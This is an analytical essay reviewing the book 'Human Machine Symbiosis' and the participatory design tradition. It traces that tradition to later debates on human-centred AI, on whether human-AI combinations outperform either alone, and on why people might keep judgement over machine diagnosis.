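Lauge Rasmussen, who wrote the book's chapter on social and technical design, had helped develop the method for ESPRIT 1217, the European factory project. In 1989 he and a colleague, Læssøe, wrote a report on human-centred methods for developing computer-aided work and another on observing a prototype "electronic sketch pad" in its organisational context. The sketch pad was presumably the ESPRIT project's sketching module.

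The six dimensions of work that Rasmussen and his co-authors used in that project would be a useful addition to a method like PROTEVS because they let users compare proposals. In the planning office, letting clerks approve simple cases would improve their grades for responsibility and qualification. But if the head of section could use the same register to count the cases each clerk closed per hour, the grade for stress control would get worse. The clerks might miss this if they only asked whether the register was easy to use.

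Users may also improve what they already have when they could have designed something different. Peter Mambrey, who worked with a German school and a local authority, told Clement and colleagues that the users' existing ideas had gone straight into the new software, and called the result "conservative". The Danish researchers Finn Kensing and Kim Halskov Madsen wrote about a method that addresses this problem, the use of "future workshops" in systems design. Participants first criticise their present situation, then imagine a better one without worrying about cost or rules, and only then work out what they could achieve. The order matters because people who begin with what is feasible tend to stay close to current practice.

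### Knowledge that passes in conversation

In her chapter on knowledge transfer, Satinder Gill asks whether practical or personal knowledge can be represented, and treats design as a case of people forming and passing on knowledge. The question mattered in practice to builders of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules. A "knowledge engineer" usually interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules.

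Satinder Gill, in *Dialogue and Design of Computer-Based Technology*, argued that the way designers and users communicate affects both the resulting system and how people use it. She applied this to knowledge engineers' interviews with specialists and to design teams working over multimedia links, whose members alternate between acting as designers and users for each other. On this view, the engineer and specialist must use the interview to find out where they misunderstand each other, rather than treat it as a way of extracting facts. The specialist may notice an unstated assumption only when the engineer gets a rule wrong.

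In *Body moves and tacit knowing*, Satinder Gill later examined what happens when such communication fails. She describes a breakdown in apprenticeship among people working in different places, which was diagnosed as "lacking experience". One example involves interpreting colours in a landscape design, and the other involves sketching together on an electronic whiteboard. In both, people had difficulty matching each other's bodily rhythm the way they would if they were properly present to one another. If she is right, better documents won't be enough, and apprentices will need to spend time working next to someone experienced. But two examples cannot show how often distance is the cause, since some apprentices would misread the colours even with the expert beside them.

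Video can preserve some of what documents leave out. *Supporting reflection and dialogue in a community of machine setters* (1996), a paper in Gill's journal, presents SPRING, a hypermedia training package for new machine setters in the spring industry. Its designers built it around recordings of the "best practice" they had found at work, and wanted it to help setters reflect on the job and talk about it. The phrase "best practice" is awkward in a tradition that rejects the "one best way". A recording supports setters' judgement if they argue about whether they would have done the same, but it is not very different from one of Taylor's instruction cards if the firm tells newcomers to copy it.

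Schmid's *Designing Practice-Based Learning Environments* begins with the shift during the 1980s and 1990s from self-contained manufacturing and service operations to large organisations that used computers and electronic communications to integrate their activities. The publisher's automatically generated keywords for the chapter include engineering education, informal learning and project work. The shift is relevant to how engineers learn because those in such organisations depend on people and processes in other places, which they can't learn about just by watching nearby colleagues.

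Gill's volume ends with a chapter by Francisco Garibaldo on workplace innovation and one by David Smith on a commercial software application. Their subjects are clear from the titles, but the rest of their content is not. A D. Smith, probably the same person, wrote a 1991 working paper for Gill's research centre in Brighton on Project MEDICA, a support system for psychiatry. He presented MEDICA as a case of participatory design, but it may not be the application in the chapter. A commercial case is particularly valuable in this field because a product has to keep going without a research grant.

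### What lasted after the researchers left

Clement and colleagues investigated what had become of the projects that researchers had presented over the previous decade at the conferences of one international working group on computers and work. They found 25 papers on projects intended to make users central to system development, and sent a short questionnaire to an author of each. Fifteen replied, and Clement and colleagues chose the ten most substantive reports, including one on PROTEVS. The table gives the outcomes of six of these projects.

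| Project | Users | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Florence, Norway | Hospital nurses | The pilot system ran until the computer crashed the following year, and the vendor did not get it working again |
| UTOPIA, Sweden and Denmark | Graphics workers | The software failed on the market, but unions later began to apply some of the ideas |
| Mambrey's projects, Germany | School and local government staff | Software was still running years later |
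| Norwegian Computing Centre | Town planning and hospital departments | The planning software sold unexpectedly well, and other hospital departments still wanted the personnel system a decade later |
| Self-Managed Office Automation Project, Canada | University secretaries | A strike led to a training programme modelled on the project |
| PROTEVS, Sweden | Local government and pharmaceutical staff | The equipment left with the researchers, and users could no longer prototype |

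In most of the projects that built a computer system, people kept using it afterwards. Participation usually ended when the organisers left. This is not very surprising, since a finished program needs little from an employer, while participation needs staff time, equipment and someone to keep it going. The Canadian project had paid for temporary staff so that secretaries could attend meetings, whereas the Norwegian nurses still had to do their regular duties. The Canadian training programme also survived partly because one of its original organisers kept working for it.

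The failures had different causes. The nurses badly wanted their system back, but they had little power in the hospital and the project had few links to senior management. Susanne Bødker, one of UTOPIA's leaders, blamed its failure on a Scandinavian market only 3 per cent the size of the American one and on the software vendor's lack of technical competence. The Norwegians did better with a commercial partner. Pape and Thoresen (1992), in *Evolutionary prototyping in a change perspective*, describe work with three municipalities and a nationwide software manufacturer, whose attitude changed once it saw the commercial implications. In the Norwegian cases where researchers had made lasting participation a main goal, some of it continued.

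Clement and colleagues concluded that the projects had basically achieved their goals, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers who had run the projects answered the questionnaire, and Clement had led the Canadian project. Nobody had done an in-depth follow-up or compared the projects with similar offices that had bought their software in the ordinary way. Researchers whose projects had gone badly were also less likely to present them at a conference, and perhaps less likely to return a questionnaire. All of this would make the projects look better than they were, so the finding that participation rarely lasted is more believable than the finding that they succeeded.

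The pattern was similar twenty years later. According to *Sustained Participatory Design* (2012), most experiments had involved either small systems, often led by researchers, or only the first stages of a larger system, after which work continued under a conventional contract. *New Approaches, Methods and Techniques*, a review of a decade of research, identifies a move towards evaluation and sustainability, so designers had at least begun to work on the problem.

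Participatory designers can reply that local learning is a result. Most of these projects were action research, which aims to improve participants' working lives as well as produce findings for others. Researchers from seven of the ten projects said that participants had become more competent with new technology and readier to take the initiative. Some projects also led to union courses and teaching materials that stayed in use for years. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, recall that participatory design was originally about possibilities and alternatives as much as specific solutions. On this view, UTOPIA had some success, because graphics workers who had seen a different kind of software could ask for it later.

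This is a good reply to anyone who judges the projects only by the software they left behind. But it doesn't show how much people learned, whether an ordinary training course would have taught them as much for less money, or whether they could use what they had learned. Clement and colleagues worried that without more democracy in the whole organisation, the knowledge users gained would reinforce the patterns that held them back. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who led the Florence project, came to a related conclusion in *User Participation*, where they argued that Scandinavian research had moved from politics to ethics and should bring the politics back. Bødker and Kyng now want lasting impact, alliances and larger scale, which suggests that they don't think local learning is enough either.

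Researchers could have answered part of this by comparing two similar departments. One would have built prototypes while the other took a course of the same length, and the researchers would have checked a year later which staff had changed anything about their work.

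## Human-machine symbiosis and human-centred AI since 1996

Lauge Rasmussen wrote the book's chapter on social and technical design. In the abstract of *From human-centred to human-context centred approach* (2007), he names socially useful production and human-machine symbiosis as the two cornerstones of the human-centred tradition. He writes that the user-centred design that came afterwards focused only on symbiosis.

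User-centred design means designing a product around the people who will use it. A team could design a missile operator's console this way by interviewing operators, trying out prototypes with them and leaving every firing decision to them. The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, who wanted useful products instead of military contracts, would have asked why the firm was making missiles.

Designers understandably dropped that question, since they can usually change an interface but not their employer's choice of product. Rasmussen may even have been generous in thinking they kept symbiosis, because a system can be easy to use without developing anyone's skill. For example, a driver who follows a satnav every day may never learn the town.

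Rasmussen wanted to extend the tradition to a "human-context centred" approach that includes sustainability, using both stories and computer simulations to explore a design's consequences. This brings back the question of what to produce, but it makes participation harder, because a design team can't invite the people who will live downstream of the factory in fifty years the way it can invite a turner to try a lathe.

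### From the lathe to superintelligence

Gill kept the contrast between calculation and judgement at the centre of *AI & Society*. He took it partly from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who subtitled his 1976 book *From Judgment to Calculation*. Gill (2015) heads his editorial *Transformative engagement* with the motto "Machines calculate, humans make judgements" and applies the contrast to fears that people will lose control of intelligent computers. He thinks the outcome depends on whether we design "machines with purpose or machines for calculation".

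The first of those phrases comes from Rosenbrock, and it now reads awkwardly. Gill means machines that serve a human purpose, but people who worry about superintelligence are often afraid of a machine with purposes of its own, and might worry less about one that only calculated.

In 2016 Gill connected the old tradition to big data through Cooley's warning that when human knowledge and experience become data, judgement becomes calculation and the person becomes an appendage of the machine. Cooley had also put his objections into a poem, *Insulting Machines* (2013). O'Neill, Stapleton and colleagues, including Gill, built *A Discourse on AI and Society* (2020) around it. In the poem, Cooley asks of a superior calculus, "will it pass the Sullenberger Hudson river test?" Chesley Sullenberger was the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, and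 everyone on board survived.

Cooley presumably meant that people can cope with situations that no programmer foresaw. But the aircraft's flight computers helped keep it from stalling while Sullenberger decided where to go, so the landing is a better example of partnership than of human judgement outperforming calculation. Accident investigators also found that pilots in a simulator could sometimes reach a runway if they turned back immediately, so a machine that reacted fast enough might have reached one too.

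By August 2020 Gill thought the problem had grown. In the 1980s it had been the move from judgement to calculation. In *Prediction paradigm*, Gill (2020) wrote that it was now "Human to Calculation". He was referring to programs that predict crime, rank job applicants or read emotions. Some of these programs reuse their own results as data. For instance, if a program sends more police to one district, they will record more crime there, which then seems to confirm the prediction.

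These programs do a different kind of harm from the automated lathe, which takes away the turner's skill. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects may lose no skill but has no say in the decision. Symbiosis does little to remedy this, because a recruiter in perfect symbiosis with the program, choosing when to consult it and what to do with its rankings, could still treat the applicant unfairly. Protecting the applicant requires reasons for the decision, an appeal or a legal limit on what the recruiter may do.

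Gill also asked why nobody had listened to the warnings of the 1970s and 1980s. He suggested that AI researchers were absorbed in technical progress, and that technology companies exploited the gap between the services individuals wanted and those public institutions could provide. Another likely reason is that the human-centred projects had published little evidence that their own systems worked better.

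When chatbots arrived, Gill (2023), in *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment*, asked whether the trouble came from a high-tech culture fascinated by building something it thought might threaten humanity. In *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!*, Gill (2024) described the danger as turning the whole person, "outer-inner", into data. He asked whether a symbiotic framework could be an alternative to a "Faustian bargain" with the machine, and mentioned the philosopher Martin Buber and the dance of Shiva as models. He left the question open, and the idea is much less useful to an engineer than the ESPRIT team's list of six dimensions of work.

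*A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025) is an editorial on one of the journal's founders. Ennals had blamed a banking collapse partly on institutions that let technologies they did not understand drive their decisions, and he refused to accept ignorance as an excuse. He also recalled that the knowledge engineers of the 1980s had expected to make many experts unnecessary, but failed because of tacit knowledge.

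That history is a weaker guide to machine learning. Expert systems depended on rules that people had stated, so they could not include knowledge that nobody could put into words. A machine-learning system can learn patterns from thousands of examples without stated rules. It may therefore reproduce some of what an expert does but cannot explain, such as recognising a suspicious shadow on an X-ray. Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell" is no longer a good reason to think that a machine can't do such a task.

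Satinder Gill's *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures* (2023) offers an account of tacit knowledge that is less exposed to this objection. She thinks tacit knowledge arises between people as they respond to each other, and includes knowing when to act as well as how. In her view, it was a mistake to place it inside individual heads, where engineers could hope to extract it. Musicians playing together, for example, adjust to one another in ways that none of them could have described in advance. This may explain why a record of what experts did is not a substitute for taking part. But machines now also take part in conversations and adjust to what people say, so she would need to specify what kind of engagement they still lack and how an observer could tell.

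### Influence and resemblance

Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic publications, counted 39 citations of *Human Machine Symbiosis* in a record from May 2026, little more than one a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the count leaves out citing works that are not in Crossref, and citations of single chapters may go to the chapters' own records, but it is still a small number for a book that set out the foundations of a field.

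The book's influence is clearest in Gill's own later writing and in the journal *AI & Society*. Gill's 2020 editorial cites the book for Rosenbrock's ideas and for its early warnings about automation, and in 2025 the journal published an article applying Cooley's ideas to tacit knowledge and intelligent systems. Later writers on symbiosis often cite the book alongside Licklider's 1960 paper. These citations show that the writers knew of the book, but they would have to say what they took from it to show that it influenced a design.

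Other work resembles the book but shows no sign of drawing on it. Flemisch and Baltzer also write about human-machine symbiosis in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?*, but their abstract draws on research into cooperative control, especially of cars. They distinguish reversible symbiosis, in which people can still do the task without the machine, from irreversible symbiosis, in which they can't. They compare the first to a rider, who can leave the horse and still walk, and the second to a centaur, which is half human and half horse and cannot be divided.

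This distinction would have helped Gill and Cooley, because it lets a firm test the concern about deskilling by switching the system off for a day and seeing what its staff can do. But Flemisch and Baltzer came up with it without relying on the human-centred tradition.

The same caution applies to the phrase "from judgment to calculation". It appears in the call for papers for *AI, Judgment and Rules*, a special issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* with an April 2026 deadline. There it describes what critics of automated decisions about welfare and pre-trial detention warn against. Weizenbaum is a more likely source than Gill, because the phrase is the subtitle of his book, which is much better known.

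### Two accounts of human-centred AI

"Human-centred AI" now refers to several different aims. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes IBM researchers who want AI to "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities", and a European Union document that puts human dignity and fundamental rights first. The IBM researchers' aim resembles Cooley's idea of a tool. The EU document's aim also covers people who never use the system, such as a rejected job applicant, whom the idea of symbiosis covers less well.

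The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave human-centred AI its best-known design framework in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and developed it in a book, *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He treats human control and automation as two separate scales, whereas engineers had often placed systems on a single scale from full human control to full automation. A piano gives the player high control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and leaves the driver no control, because it has to act faster than a person can. A digital camera can be high on both, since it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both in most systems.

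This improves on dividing tasks into creative ones for people and routine ones for computers, the scheme Cooley had criticised. But high control does not guarantee skilled work. A lift passenger controls a highly automated machine by pressing a button, and needs none of the old lift operator's skill. Shneiderman wants technology to increase people's abilities and creativity, but his two scales don't measure whether people could still manage without it.

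Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, starts from the relationship between people and a technology. Guest counts as AI anything that appears to do some human cognitive labour, including an abacus, and sorts the relationships into three kinds. Replacement is neutral and leaves people's skills unchanged. Enhancement is beneficial and gives them new skills, as the abacus does for mental arithmetic. Displacement is harmful because it deskills people and hides the human work that the technology depends on.

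The same device can fall under different headings. An adult who knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator, but a child who uses one before learning to add may never learn. Guest's displacement is close to what Cooley meant by a machine that takes over a skill, and Cooley's example of recorded lathe cuts also shows that a device's effect depends largely on who uses it and for what.

Guest then classes the use of language models for essay writing, image generators for art and chatbots for companionship as displacement. This is convincing for a student who hands in an essay the model wrote, but less so for a historian who writes a chapter and asks a model to look for errors, since the historian still does the writing and can check each suggestion. By Guest's own method, these two uses should probably get different labels.

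| Question | Gill's book and its tradition | Shneiderman | Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the purpose? | The people doing the work, with society having a say in what they produce | Users, within products that organisations choose and independent bodies oversee | Often the companies that own the systems, which Guest criticises |
| What happens to skill? | The work should use and develop it | Tools should extend people's abilities | Loss of skill marks a relationship as harmful |
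| Who takes part in design? | Future users, who in some projects build the prototypes | Professional designers, who consult and test with users | Guest offers a way to judge technologies, not a procedure for designing them |

Guest brings back some of the political concerns that Rasmussen thought designers had lost. The book's symbiosis is between a person and a machine. Guest adds the low-paid workers who label data and correct a model's output, and who may be invisible to the model's user. A system could be good for its user and bad for these workers, and neither the book's definition nor Shneiderman's two scales would show this.

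### Do people and machines do better together?

Gill claimed in his 2016 editorial that combining human skill with machine calculation could lead to "much enhanced productivity" as well as richer expertise. Experiments can test the productivity claim. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 effect sizes from over 100 recent experiments. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives a favourable answer.

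For each result, they compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their measure, Hedges' g, is

g = J(C − B)/s

where C is the average performance of the combination, B is the average of the better partner alone, s is the standard deviation of the results and J is a small correction for sample size. A positive g means that the two together beat both of them separately. The average was −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so the combinations did significantly worse than the better partner.

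AI could still help people, as two tasks from one of the experiments show. When people sorted pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The AI helped people with the reviews, but they would have done better to accept all its answers.

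Across the experiments, too, combinations gained when people were better than the AI alone and lost when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when the machine is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule correct answers and accept incorrect ones. O'Neill and colleagues had worried that people would accept a machine's calculation without judgement, but the hotel review results suggest that wrongly rejecting it can do as much harm.

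In nearly all of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. That fits the book's definition of symbiosis, in which the person keeps judgement. Cooley could still object that it is a poor version of what he wanted. The AI offers an answer and the person accepts or rejects it, which is closer to HARNESS than to Rosenbrock's design program. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more favourable results for creating content than for making decisions. This gives the objection a little support, since people who write or draw with AI can usually revise as they go.

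Most experiments were also too short to show whether working with a machine builds skill over several years, so they do not refute the tradition's hopes for a well-designed workplace. But they count against the general belief that a person and a machine will do better together because they have different strengths. Anyone who thinks a more interactive design would reverse the result now needs to show it in a study that includes the machine alone as a comparison.

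If human-AI combinations mainly gain where people are better than AI, then as AI improves, giving a person the final say could make the result worse on more tasks. Diagnosis may already be one of them. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to the company's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

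The physicians were generalists, and specialists might have done better on cases in their own fields. Simulated patients also show no physical reactions, such as wincing when a doctor presses on the stomach. But choosing the next question or test under uncertainty is the kind of task Cooley expected people to do better than machines. The gap is large enough that "machines calculate, humans make judgements" no longer describes which of them can diagnose. If people should keep that judgement, the reason has to be something other than their ability to diagnose.

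### Judgement without superior ability

Cooley and Gill wanted people to keep judgement even if machines became better at it, so their case can also draw on other reasons, such as purpose. Whether an 85-year-old with cancer should have chemotherapy depends on how she wants to spend the time she has left, and someone would still have to ask her even if a system could diagnose perfectly. The designers of the Greater London Enterprise Board's medical expert system wanted to leave room for this conversation.

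This protects the patient's judgement more clearly than the doctor's. The patient can choose her treatment after a machine has diagnosed her, and might choose better because the diagnosis is more often right.

Another reason is responsibility. In a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) published in May, the speaker accepted that a government might use AI to decide the amount of someone's pension. But a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge the result, and the speaker argued that people should give up the right to have a human make it only with fully informed consent, and after a careful public debate and a change in the law. The speaker's argument does not depend on judges being more accurate than machines. It also allows people to consent to a decision by a machine, and a patient who knew the figures from the Microsoft study might well do so.

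The argument from skill is that people will need their skills when the machine fails. Guest quotes a warning that cosmonauts who only monitor automatic systems will lose the skills they need in an emergency. In Flemisch and Baltzer's terms, a hospital would want to remain a rider and not become half of a centaur. But staff can keep a skill without using it on every case. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and doctors could work through old cases before seeing the machine's answer.

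The remaining argument is that skilled work is valuable to the people who do it, which can't be refuted with accuracy figures. A machinist may reasonably want a job that requires thought even if an automated cell would produce slightly more. If the machinist is a little slower, the firm loses some time and perhaps some steel, but if a doctor keeps the final say over a diagnosis that the machine would more often get right, the harm from the extra errors falls on the patient. The tradition's case for skilled work is therefore much stronger in machining than in medicine, unless its supporters can design a partnership in which the doctor's involvement improves the diagnosis.
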